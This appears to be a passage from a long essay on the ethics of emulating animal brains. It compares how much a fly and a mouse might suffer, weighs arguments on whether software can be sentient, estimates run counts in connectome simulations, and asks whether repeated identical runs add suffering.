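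Evolution also gives a reason to doubt that animals with more neurons can feel worse pain. Once an animal is fleeing as fast as it can, more activity in its pain circuits can't help it escape, so natural selection wouldn't obviously keep raising the maximum intensity of pain as brains grow.

Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one component of a broader measure, and Rethink Priorities adds in its summary that people should not dismiss them entirely. Birch gives them a smaller role because he bases precautions on markers of sentience, not brain size. Under his approach, a fly emulation with the relevant markers would warrant precautions despite its tiny brain, but this does not establish how many fly runs are as bad as one mouse run.

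### Whether simple minds might suffer more

People can make pain easier to bear by distracting themselves or reinterpreting what they feel. Shriver cites the suggestion that less sophisticated animals cannot do this and may therefore suffer more intensely. A person at the dentist knows that the pain is useful and will end, but a mouse cannot put its pain in context. Russell and Burch had a similar worry about lower vertebrates. But understanding sometimes makes suffering worse, because a person can also dread next week's appointment.

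*Might intense agony be widespread* brings together further arguments for intense pain in simple animals. Richard Dawkins suggested that if pain teaches an animal what to avoid, a slow learner may need more intense pain. Brian Tomasik argues that intensity may depend on the share of a mind that pain takes up. An animal with 10,000 neurons, all of them processing pain, might be worse off than one that uses 10,000 of its 10 million neurons for pain, because the first animal would have no room for anything else.

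These arguments show that intense pain in simple animals is possible, but they don't make it likely. A fly could jump away from heat because its escape circuit has a low threshold, without feeling anything intense. Alonso and Schuck-Paim propose treating the capacity for strong feelings as an evolved trait with drawbacks as well as benefits. We don't know whether extreme pain requires extra energy or more elaborate circuits, but if it does, we should not expect it in an animal that a milder signal would protect equally well.

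### How Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges

A team led by the philosopher Bob Fischer at Rethink Priorities tried to replace neuron counts with a broader measure. An animal's welfare range is the difference in welfare between its worst and best possible states. If a human's welfare can vary from −50 to 50 and an animal's from −5 to 5, the animal's range is a tenth of the human's.

The formula for expected suffering depends on how bad an animal's welfare can get, which the published welfare range doesn't show. An animal whose welfare varies from −9 to 1 has the same range as one whose welfare varies from −5 to 5, but its worst state is nearly twice as bad.

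The team assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences determine how well a life goes. They used theories of what these experiences are for, such as learning from harm or comparing options, to list traits that might show how well an animal does these things. They then searched the literature for evidence of over 90 traits in 11 farmed species.

Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes the calculation. Reviewers judged whether each animal had each trait, and the team converted their judgements into probabilities. "Likely yes" became a probability between 75 and 100 percent, for example, while "unknown" became zero. In each of 10,000 simulations, a program drew a set of traits for the animal and added them up, counting those the team was most confident about five times. The welfare range was then

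W = p × c × f(A) / f(H),

where A is the animal's total, H is the human total, c is a correction for how fast the animal may experience time, and p is the probability that it is sentient. The team assumed that humans have every trait.

The function f differs between models. The simplest model leaves the total unchanged, so an animal with 40 percent of the human total scores 0.4. Another model cubes the totals, so the same animal scores 0.064. The team gave equal weight to nine models, eight of this kind and one based only on neuron counts.

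These are the results for the insects, the fish and the only mammal in the study, with a human's range set to 1:

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Honeybee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |

The estimates are very uncertain. The one for pigs spans a factor of about 200, mostly because of the neuron-count model. Without that model, the 5th percentile rises from 0.005 to 0.199, but the median increases only slightly.

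None of the animals in the ascending order has an estimated welfare range. Duffy gives only probabilities of sentience for the fruit fly and *C. elegans*, and the study did not include zebrafish, mice or any non-human primate. The closest substitutes are the black soldier fly for the fruit fly and the pig for the mouse.

The team is more confident in its broad conclusions than in the numbers. If the animals are sentient, it gives a 70 percent chance that the ranges of the non-human vertebrates are all within a factor of two of each other, and a 60 percent chance that the ranges of the invertebrates are all within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates' ranges. If the same holds for mice and fruit flies, a fly's range is probably at least a hundredth of a mouse's.

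### Criticisms and later changes

The method favours animals that scientists have studied thoroughly, because an unknown trait counts as absent. The team gave the fruit fly and the black soldier fly the same starting estimate of sentience, but after it added the evidence on traits, the average probability was 45 percent for the fruit fly and 29 percent for the black soldier fly. Some of this difference may be real, but it may also reflect how much more biologists have studied fruit flies. According to Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, researchers often know least about emotional traits, which are probably among the most relevant to suffering.

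The neuron-count model also has data problems. *Neuron count based measures may currently underweight* recommends scepticism about the counts for farmed fish. Duffy's ratio implies that salmon and carp have about 14 million neurons, not many more than the roughly 10 million in an adult zebrafish, a much smaller fish.

The team also found it implausible that honeybees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but left the result unchanged because they could not find a principled way to correct it. They expect that rejecting hedonism would lower the animals' figures by at most about two-thirds.

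Fischer's team revised the estimates for a 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the basic method did not change, and still holds that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours. *Might intense agony be widespread* gives the book's average for shrimp as 8 percent of a human's range, down from 19 percent, and for carp as 24 percent, up from 17.5 percent.

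The shrimp figure of 8 percent combines three models. An "equality model", which gives all sentient animals the same range, puts shrimp at 40 percent after allowing for doubt about their sentience. A model that adds up traits puts them at 6.6 percent, and one based on neurophysiology puts them at 0.035 percent. The book gives the equality model a weight of only 10 percent, but that model contributes half of the combined figure. The team had left it out of the earlier study because critics might accuse them of biasing the results in favour of animals.

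Grilo thinks the choice and weighting of models are largely arbitrary. He also raises the deeper problem that an animal's choices alone cannot reveal how intense its feelings are. If an animal chooses whatever it expects to feel best, multiplying the intensity of all its pleasures and pains by the same positive number would not change its preferences between actions, so it would behave exactly as before.

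This is a serious objection to any estimate based on behaviour, but it does not show that flies feel little. It applies equally to inferring mild pain from simple behaviour and to inferring agony from frantic struggling. Estimating how intense a fly's pain is requires an assumption about which brain processes produce intensity, and nobody has a well-supported one.

### The weight of a fly compared with a mouse

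We can still calculate what each assumption implies. Let n be the number of neurons. If intensity is proportional to n raised to some power k, a fly's weight relative to a mouse is

(140,000 / 70,000,000)^k = 0.002^k.

Linear scaling means k = 1, and square-root scaling means k = 0.5. Logarithmic scaling uses log(140,000) / log(70,000,000) instead. Grilo considers values of k from 0 to 2 reasonable.

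The welfare-range estimates include the probability of sentience, which p already covers, so we divide it out. For the black soldier fly, dividing Duffy's average range by its average probability of sentience gives 0.044 / 0.294, or about 0.15. The same calculation gives about 0.52 for the pig, so the fly's weight is 0.15 / 0.52, or about 0.29. This is approximate, partly because some traits count towards both sentience and welfare range. Dividing the published medians instead would give about 1/40, but much of that difference comes from doubt about whether the fly feels anything.

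The table assumes that both animals are sentient.

| Method | Fly's weight (mouse = 1) | Flies equal to one mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (k = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm of neuron number | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Welfare ranges, honeybee and pig | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| Welfare ranges, black soldier fly and pig | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| Square root of neuron number (k = 0.5) | 0.045 | 22 |
| Neuron number (k = 1) | 0.002 | 500 |
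| Synapse number | 0.00023 | 4,400 |
| Brain volume | 0.00009 | 11,000 |
| Square of neuron number (k = 2) | 0.000004 | 250,000 |

Even among the logarithmic, square-root and linear methods, the fly's weight varies by a factor of more than 300, which is far more than the uncertainty about whether flies are sentient.

Logarithmic scaling gives oddly high weights to very small brains. A worm with 300 neurons gets almost a third of a mouse's weight, compared with about 1/480 under square-root scaling and 1/230,000 under linear scaling. The weights also depend on the unit used to count neurons. If we count in thousands, the fly's weight falls from 0.66 to 0.44 of a mouse's, although the animals are the same. Power laws give the same relative weights in any unit, but we can't derive the right power from any theory of pain.

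Shriver's objections make linear scaling with neuron count hard to defend as a best guess. Scaling with brain volume is worse, because it gives weight to tissue simply for taking up space. Steep discounts for small brains remain possible, since the objections show only that we lack a good reason to expect them. A weight anywhere from 1/500 to about 2/3 seems defensible for the fly, and weights above about 1/30 seem more likely than those below it.

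The earlier example, in which a fly run was 1/1000 as bad as a mouse run, is therefore at the optimistic end. It matches linear scaling by neuron count with a 50 percent chance that flies are sentient, if the two runs are otherwise equal. With the black soldier fly's welfare range instead of neuron counts, and the same chance of sentience, a fly run is about 1/7 as bad.

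## Whether an emulation would share the animal's capacity to suffer

Whether a fly has 1/500 or 2/3 of a mouse's capacity to suffer, the figure describes living animals. It applies to emulations only if software can suffer too. In the formula for expected suffering, q is the probability that an emulation is sentient if the original animal is. It helps to split it in two:

q = c × g.

Here c is the probability that a complete and accurate emulation would share the animal's sentience, which is what philosophers mostly argue about. Assuming that such an emulation would, g is the probability that a particular model is accurate enough to do so.

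### The functionalist case

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes functionalism as the view that consciousness depends on what a system does, regardless of what it is made of. What a system does includes how its internal parts affect one another, so a program that only copied a mouse's movements would not count as doing what the mouse does. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant organisation is a computation, which any suitable computer could carry out. If that is right, an emulation that carried out the same computation would share the animal's capacity to suffer, so c is 1.

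In the best-known argument for this view, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed in detail, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person goes on talking and behaving as before. It seems odd to suppose that their experience fades while their behaviour stays the same, and no single replacement looks like the point where it would vanish. The silicon brain is therefore presumably conscious, and an emulation with the same organisation should be too.

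The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If the material matters, experience would change as the surgeons replaced it, whatever the person said. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that a silicon part could do exactly what a neuron does. It might respond a millisecond late, for example. Such differences would add up across a brain until its inner workings and behaviour had changed, and experience might change with them. Chalmers has argued that real neurons are noisy, so a replacement only has to do something the neuron might have done. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer test for emulations follows the same reasoning. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity, so small differences compound.

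This argument is stronger against perfect copies than against good ones. A slight fever also alters the timing of neurons, but people who have one are still conscious.

Birch leaves the dispute open, but thinks a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of a mouse, moving around a virtual world or controlling a robot, would be a sentience candidate if it showed the same pattern of behaviour that makes a living mouse one. He accepts that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, but thinks we should not risk assuming that it does.

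Such an emulation would be no more intelligent than a mouse. It would fail any test based on language, and Birch fears that its makers would treat it as a plaything. His argument is a good reason to take precautions but does not give a value for c, since a realistic possibility can still be fairly unlikely.

### The case for biology

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He points out that simulating something does not always produce it. Nothing gets wet when a computer simulates a rainstorm, but a computer that plays chess is playing a version of chess. If pain is like rain, an emulated mouse feels none, however accurate the emulation. Functionalists think pain is more like chess, so an accurate emulation could feel it.

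Seth sees no division in the brain like the one between a computer's software and hardware, which lets the same software run on different machines. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up, so their signals also help keep them alive. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes straight through cell membranes, and an artificial brain would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Seth also thinks that emotions arise from the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which help keep the body alive. He thinks this self-maintenance extends down to single cells, whereas a computer does not have to rebuild itself to keep existing.

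These arguments affect different parts of q. Nitric oxide lowers g because it makes an accurate emulation harder to build, but it does not affect c, since a modeller could in principle calculate how it spreads. Only the claim that consciousness requires a living body lowers c, and it is the most speculative part of the case. A modeller could give the emulated mouse an emulated metabolism, so that it would starve if it did not eat. Seth would reply that this helps only if computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. He also admits that his whole case may be wrong.

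Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine might not have to be alive but would need some of the physical properties of a nervous system. Besides sending signals from cell to cell, brains produce electrical rhythms across large regions. He describes an experiment in which flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Flies normally attend to the larger object, but the experimenters used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains when they saw the smaller one. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller object, and a rhythm of 20–30 cycles per second in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

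He conjectures that experience depends on cell-to-cell signals combined with these wider rhythms, and that a machine would have to produce the rhythms physically rather than just calculate them. Flies have these rhythms, and so does *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, but he does not know whether nematodes do. Ordinary computers do not produce them, whatever program they run.

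The experiment is good evidence that the rhythms have something to do with attention. It doesn't show that the rhythms must be physical, because an accurate emulation would include their effects on the neurons. Block has also asked why, if the rhythms matter so much, the flicker of electric lights doesn't have obvious effects on what people experience. Godfrey-Smith concedes that this is a good question.

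Neither side has a decisive argument, and values of c anywhere from about 10 to 80 percent seem defensible.

### What present models leave out

Even a convinced functionalist should doubt that the existing models are sentient. Shiu's fly model treats each neuron as a simple threshold unit and has no learning, hormones or hunger, so it can't learn to avoid harm or tolerate more of it when hungry. Of the eight markers of sentience that Birch's team used, it could satisfy at most the three that concern anatomy.

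Some of these gaps may matter more for suffering than for other experiences. Morphine can make pain less distressing to mice without stopping them from detecting it, so a model without such chemical signals might register harm but have nothing that corresponds to the unpleasantness. The lack of learning is harder to interpret. Some people think a system with fixed connections cannot be sentient, and Birch told 80,000 Hours that they could be right but that nobody can be sure.

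Threshold units also leave out what happens inside a neuron. Birch gives an example from *C. elegans*, which steers towards a smell by sweeping its head from side to side. In a single neuron, one part of the output branch tracks the position of the head, another tracks the strength of the smell, and the cell combines the two. A model that gives each neuron only one state cannot reproduce this combination. The loss may be worst in the smallest brains, where each cell performs more functions.

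Accuracy also changes as a project goes on. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and then attempts a human emulation called Emma. She starts as an average of thousands of brain scans, and her processing is so disordered that it is unclear whether she can be conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis and plausibly has emotions. The doubts about such emulations lessen as they come to resemble normal brains. If real projects follow this pattern, g is low for the many early runs of a stage and higher for the later ones.

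### The digital sphinx

We can't judge a model's accuracy by watching it, as *The digital sphinx* (Brunton and colleagues, 2026) shows. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm's brain to a simulated fly's body and trained the combined model to walk.

The sphinx has three parts. The first is a network of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, which the team kept fixed. Its connections come from the worm's wiring map, but the team had to assume its electrical properties. The second is a virtual fly body in a physics simulator, which sends sensory information to the worm network. The third is an ordinary artificial neural network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The team trained this third part by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements and adjusts itself to earn a higher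 score, in this case for walking like a real fly.

The sphinx, a model that connects a worm's neural wiring to a fly's body, learned to walk convincingly even though worms have no legs. It cannot be an emulation of a fly, because its wiring comes from a worm. Brunton's team argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the part that drives the legs.

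They had not tested this, and the reviewers asked them to try a random network or a shuffled version of the worm's. One reviewer pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the worm network might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking, and that it might do much worse at something like visual navigation. Both points limit what the study tells us about worm circuits. But walking still isn't evidence that a fly emulation is faithful, because the sphinx can walk and is not a faithful emulation of a fly.

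The team posted the study about two weeks after Eon announced its fly, whose legs also depend on trained controllers. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected in this way might make the same body walk. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agrees that its fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

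Birch describes a related difficulty he calls the gaming problem. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. Unlike a person's grimace, which is good evidence of pain, the robot's is worthless as evidence because its designers programmed it to imitate people. Someone could likewise train a virtual fly to groom a burnt antenna. If accurate and inaccurate models are equally likely to learn a behaviour, seeing it should not change our estimate of g.

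### Behaviour that depends on the wiring

Behaviour is better evidence when nobody has trained the model to produce it. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 threshold neurons from a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept the settings of Shiu's model and connected the network to a virtual body by two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. Twenty virtual flies, differing only in their random inputs and starting conditions, searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources behind walls.

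| Version of the model | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron's number and type of connections unchanged | 18% |
| Mushroom bodies disabled | 11% |
| Leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The rewired network is the kind of control that the reviewers wanted for the sphinx. Its poor score shows that the fly's wiring contributes a great deal to the navigation. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that a trainable controller also benefited from being built on the fly's connectome, making smaller errors and learning faster when imitating fly movements. This is evidence that the wiring is a useful design, but a controller can have a useful design without working as a fly's brain does.

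Minnick and colleagues' model still differs from a fly in ways that could matter for sentience. Only seven of 15 pathways with known roles passed all their tests. An approaching object excited the neuron that triggers an escape jump, but the signal went no further until the team added a stand-in for a missing electrical connection. A smell activated 68 percent of the neurons that store odour memories, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly, and the activity continued after the input stopped. The team brought the activity down to a realistic level by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent.

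They also added a form of learning in which dopamine weakens some of the synapses leading out of the mushroom bodies. The virtual fly then turned away from a smell it had approached before. Living flies learn in a similar way, so this is more than an imitation of avoidance. It moves the model a little closer to meeting the markers for sentience, and modellers who continue in this direction will raise g.

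### How q affects the order

If q is the same for flies and mice, it cancels out of the break-even condition, so Seth and a functionalist should choose the same order.

Strictly, c can differ between animals. Suppose functionalism has a 50 percent chance of being true, and flies have a 40 percent chance of being sentient if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If flies are sentient, the probability of functionalism rises to 67 percent. Suppose also that mice are sentient either way, so for them it stays at 50 percent. For someone who attributes sentience to flies because of their electrical rhythms, as Godfrey-Smith might, c would be lower for flies than for mice. Either effect is probably small compared with the differences in g.

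Suppose g averages 10 percent across fly runs and 2 percent across mouse runs. Relative to a mouse run, a fly run is then five times as bad as before. In the example where a fly run was 1/1000 as bad as a mouse run, the limit falls from 300,000 fly runs to 60,000. If a fly run was 1/7 as bad, the limit falls from 2,100 to 420. Emulating small brains more completely than large ones therefore weakens the case for starting with small brains.

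Current emulations of different species are probably not equally likely to share the animal's capacity to suffer. The fly models use measured wiring for a whole brain, while the largest mouse model uses inferred wiring for the cortex alone. If Merker is right that the midbrain matters most, the fly models are more likely to share that capacity, because they include the insect counterpart of the midbrain and the mouse model has no midbrain. People who think a cortex alone can be sentient could reasonably rank the mouse model higher, because its neurons are more detailed. Simpler animals do not always have more complete models, since the most complete worm model has fewer than half the worm's neurons.

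For both flies and mice, g is probably very low today, so current models are unlikely to cause much suffering. The gap between the two values of g will matter more as fly models acquire learning and internal states. It should narrow again if researchers map and model a whole mouse brain. Until then, they will be running models of only partial mouse brains, and avoiding those runs will prevent less suffering than avoiding the same number of runs of a whole mouse brain.

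## How many runs each stage needs, and whether copies count

A single run of a current fly model probably causes little suffering, if any, but researchers run these models tens of thousands of times. The number of runs and the simulated time per run are the easiest parts of the formula to check, because published methods often give enough detail to calculate them.

### Counts from published models

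In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) ran each experiment 30 times, simulating one second each time. The 30 runs differ only in the random timing of the spikes fed to the stimulated neurons. To find which neurons a fly needs to extend its proboscis towards sugar, the team silenced 200 neurons one at a time and tested each at eight strengths of the sugar signal. They give no total, but the design implies 200 × 8 × 30 = 48,000 runs. A search for the neurons behind antennal grooming activated 300 neurons at four strengths, which implies another 36,000. Tests of water-sensing neurons repeated much of the sugar work, so the whole study probably took well over 100,000 runs. That is more than a third of the 300,000 fly runs at which the earlier example broke even, and it excludes any runs the team made while choosing the synapse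 strength.

Other laboratories have kept the same default of 30 one-second trials per simulation. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* and *From perception to valence* both used it with Shiu's model. The latter also varied the strength of a synapse, and each extra value adds another full set of trials.

Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, needed many runs for a different reason. Their model covers 4,604 neurons that control a fly's front legs. Nobody has measured how easily each of these neurons fires or how quickly it responds, which leaves the model with 18,416 unknown values. The team drew these values at random for every run instead of fitting them, and looked for results that held across the draws. They activated 933 descending neurons one at a time, with 16 random draws for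 each, for a total of 14,928 runs.

One of these neurons, DNg100, reliably produced a stepping rhythm. To find the smallest circuit that could generate it, a program silenced interneurons one by one and removed each one if the rhythm continued without it. The team repeated this pruning 1,024 times, and in most cases only three interneurons remained. The network starts with 3,142 interneurons, so testing them one at a time would take over 3,000 runs per repetition, or about 3.2 million in total. The total is lower if the program removed inactive neurons in batches.

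I calculated these figures from the designs, assuming that Pugliese's runs lasted one second because the published traces are about that long.

| Experiment | What the model covers | Runs | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu, silencing neurons during sugar signals | whole fly brain | 48,000 | 13 hours |
| Shiu, activating neurons linked to grooming | whole fly brain | 36,000 | 10 hours |
| Shiu, 106 cell types at three strengths | whole fly brain | 9,540 | 2.7 hours |
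| Pugliese, activating descending neurons | front-leg part of the nerve cord | 14,928 | 4 hours |
| Pugliese, pruning for DNg100 in the male map | front-leg part of the nerve cord | about 3.2 million, if one cell at a time | 37 days |

The largest total is probably the least worrying, because those runs simulate a nerve cord without a brain. Pugliese and colleagues tested their prediction about the neuron DNg100 in decapitated flies, which walked when light activated it. Someone who thinks a fly's experience depends on its central complex, a part of the brain, can leave the nerve-cord runs out of the sum.

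Worm modellers often search for unknown settings with an evolutionary algorithm. The program starts with a population of models with random settings, runs and scores each one, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. Olivares, Izquierdo and Beer (2018) used this method in *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator* to fit a model of a repeating unit of the worm's nerve cord to recorded activity. The number of runs is the population size times the number of generations, so a hypothetical search with 100 models over 1,000 generations would take 100,000 runs, nearly all of them on models that the search then discards.

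Training a virtual body adds to the number of runs only if it involves running the brain model. Eon Systems used walking controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies, and that training didn't run the brain model. In the digital sphinx, the worm's network connected the senses to the legs, so every attempt at walking was also a run of the worm model. Once finished, an embodied fly needs only a few long runs. One minute of Eon's fly contains as much simulated time as two of Shiu's 30-run experiments.

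### Why small brains get more runs

Shiu's model takes about five minutes to simulate one second on a single processor thread, so a workstation with 32 threads could finish the 48,000-run screen in a little over five days. A mouse brain has about 4,400 times as many synapses. If computing time grew in proportion, the same screen on a whole mouse brain would take that workstation 63 years, and the model would not fit in its memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate an insect's entire nervous system, while mammalian models are limited by memory and by how fast processors can exchange data.

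Comparable run counts for the mouse visual cortex model and the Fugaku simulation are hard to find, but the computing power each run needs must keep the counts low. The human-scale simulation at Fudan University covered about five minutes of biological time, less than one percent of what Shiu's sugar screen covered.

This doesn't mean a mouse emulation needs fewer runs than a fly emulation. *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks* explains that large cortical models need several free settings calibrated systematically and at once, which takes a lot of computing power and memory. A mouse has more types of neuron to calibrate than a fly, and its wiring will be less certain for some time. Mouse modellers therefore probably make fewer runs than they would like, and cheaper computing would let them make more. Today's run counts are a reasonable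 guide to the fly stage but are probably too low for the mouse stage.

### The fly projects of September 2026

Because runs take little computing power, people outside laboratories can also make them. The *Doom* and *Super Mario 64* demonstrations appeared within four days of the male fly map's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes later social media posts in which virtual flies played *Minecraft*, steered a robot and traded cryptocurrency. It also mentions a Reddit user who worried that people were torturing the flies.

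Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked for the code behind these demonstrations. Most of the projects whose code he found lack a full sensorimotor loop, in which what the fly sees would control the game through the measured wiring alone. The creator of the fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, said it had overlearned one song and could not play others, so it makes little use of what it sees. Other projects add a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, and that program can produce most of the behavior. Others train the connections themselves, so the wiring is no longer the fly's. Mineault says getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

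He also says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is probably right about these models, because they use very simple neurons and lack most of what makes a living fly a candidate for sentience. The missing loop is a weaker reason, because a network can run in full even if its activity has no useful effect on the game.

If later models are more complete, the same habits could matter a great deal. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist repeatedly changing and rerunning a model on home hardware, with every five simulated seconds taking ten minutes or more. That allows at most 12 minutes of fly time a day. But a thousand people doing this for a week could produce up to 1,400 hours, over a hundred times as much as Shiu's sugar screen. No laboratory would have planned these runs, and no ethics committee could stop them, because the map and much of the code are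 public.

*A real fly brain* makes copying easier still. It runs a simplified fly brain, nerve cord and body in a browser tab, as a game in which players fire descending neurons to steer the fly to a target. When someone shares a run, the recipient's computer simulates the same neurons again, with exactly the same result, instead of playing a recording, so if a thousand people open the link, the same second of fly activity runs a thousand more times.

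### Whether an exact copy adds suffering

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. Under the view he calls Duplication, the brains produce two streams of experience, and under Unification they produce only one.

Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by describing what would follow if Unification were true. Someone about to copy a brain in severe pain would have no reason to hesitate, because the pain already exists. Torturing a person would be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. And if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, chance has already produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so nobody could cause any additional pain.

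Unification also makes experience depend on distant events. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never occurred anywhere before, and stop at 10:34. Bostrom also argues that unification would undermine our reason to trust measurements. In an infinite universe, some observers get the temperature of the cosmic background radiation wrong. We can trust our own measurement because accurate observations are far more common than mistaken ones, but accurate observations would not be more common if identical experiences counted only once.

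The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains on an operating table, with surgeons swapping matching pieces until all the matter had changed places. He argued that if you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side even though there was no moment when you moved, so you must have been on both sides from the start. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that two streams of experience could have existed throughout, whichever one was yours.

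These arguments seem strong to me where suffering is concerned,

 although they leave open what counts as a second copy inside a computer. Bostrom's answer is to imagine splitting every wire of a computer lengthwise and sliding insulation between the halves. Before the insulation is in place, the halves can only act together. Afterwards, each half could respond to a different input, and Bostrom thinks this independence is what makes two minds. By this test, a graphics processor that simulates 30 flies side by side is running 30 copies, because each has its own state and could receive its own input. Playing back a recording adds no copy, because nothing in a recording could respond to anything. The makers of a browser fly could therefore avoid the whole problem by sharing recordings.

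### Kent on repeated lives

The physicist Adrian Kent is more sympathetic to the idea that repeats add little. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), he imagines scanning the brains of several terminally ill 21-year-olds and letting them live on as emulations, sealed off from the rest of the world. We could give one of them, Alice, the same life N times, or give N different people one life each. Replication futility is the view that repeating Alice's life adds no value. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that it adds less than giving a life to someone new. Kent sees no good reason to care whether the repeats happen one after another or all at once.

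Kent finds at least the weaker view hard to resist. To him, a universe with a billion identical Alices seems less interesting than one with a billion different people, and giving Alice all the lives seems unfair. He also says he would feel little extra gratitude for a promise to repeat a year of his life exactly.

However, Kent is discussing lives worth living, and most of these reasons do not carry over to suffering. A second hour of agony is no less bad for being identical to the first. Fairness even suggests that repeating one person's suffering is worse, since it seems worse to give Alice all the pain than to spread it among different people. The reason that does carry over is Kent's suggestion that, if experience depends only on how a system processes information, perhaps running the same process twice produces only one set of experiences. This is Unification again, and it faces Bostrom's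 objections.

### Reruns, random noise and parameter sweeps

Kent's argument goes further than Unification because it also covers runs that are almost the same. Suppose one copy of Alice occasionally sees a slightly different shade of red. It would be odd if this change turned a repeat that adds no value into a life of full value. So if exact repeats add nothing, near-repeats should add very little.

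The choice between these views can change the effective number of runs enormously.

| Runs | Duplication | Only exact repeats add nothing | Near-repeats also add very little |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared fly run, executed 1,000 times | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One of Shiu's experiments, with 30 noisy trials | 30 | 30 | slightly over 1 |
| Shiu's sugar screen | 48,000 | 48,000 | roughly 8 to 1,600 |

The middle column applies if random differences in spike timing are enough to make the experiences different. In the last column, 1,600 is the number of combinations of silenced neuron and sugar strength. Someone who thinks silencing one neuron out of 127,400 hardly changes the experience might reduce that to eight, one for each strength of the sugar signal.

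Parameter sweeps are harder to classify. When Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30 percent weaker or stronger, and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, at least 90 percent of the model's predictions stayed the same. Under Kent's reasoning, these versions might count as near-repeats. Pugliese's random draws differ from each other much more. The models in an evolutionary search start out very different and become very similar, so the discount for near-repeats would grow as the search went on. But the later models are also more accurate, and so more likely to feel something.

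Kent does not offer a way to measure how similar two lives are, and asks whether one worker ant's life differs much from another's. This is a good reason to doubt that similar lives should count for less. Laboratory mice of the same inbred strain are almost identical genetically and live in almost identical cages. If a hundred of them have the same injury, few people would say that the pain of the other ninety-nine hardly matters after the first. If nearly identical lives count in full, Kent's point about tiny changes suggests that exact copies do too.

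Uncertainty about whether copies count makes less difference than the table suggests. Someone who gives Unification a 20 percent chance should treat 1,000 identical reruns as about 800, and an even chance reduces them to about 500. The number falls much further only if one is nearly certain that copies do not count. Any discount would favour starting with small brains, because people rerun them most.

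### Runs that last a second

The formula treats 48,000 one-second runs the same as one 13-hour run. That might be wrong if experience takes time to begin. Bostrom assumes that a single computational step is far too simple to produce any experience, and that even a fragment of a stream of experience needs many steps over a long enough period. If experience takes 0.3 seconds to begin (an invented figure), the sugar screen contains about nine hours of possible experience instead of 13, while one continuous run would lose only 0.3 seconds. If it takes longer than a second, the screen contains none.

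One second is long enough for a person to feel a burn, and it is long compared with the 1.8 milliseconds a signal takes to cross a synapse in Shiu's model. A one-second run is too short for dread or exhaustion, but the model could not produce these in an hour either, because it has no learning or lasting internal states. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the value of an experience depends on its objective duration or on how long it feels. Nobody knows how the two compare for a fly model.

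Counting every run as equally bad overstates the total suffering, because runs simulate different stimuli. Even the strongest sugar signal activates only 455 of the 127,400 neurons in Shiu's model, and if the model felt anything, a taste of sugar would more likely be pleasant than painful. Runs that stimulate bitter-sensing neurons are more plausible candidates for suffering.

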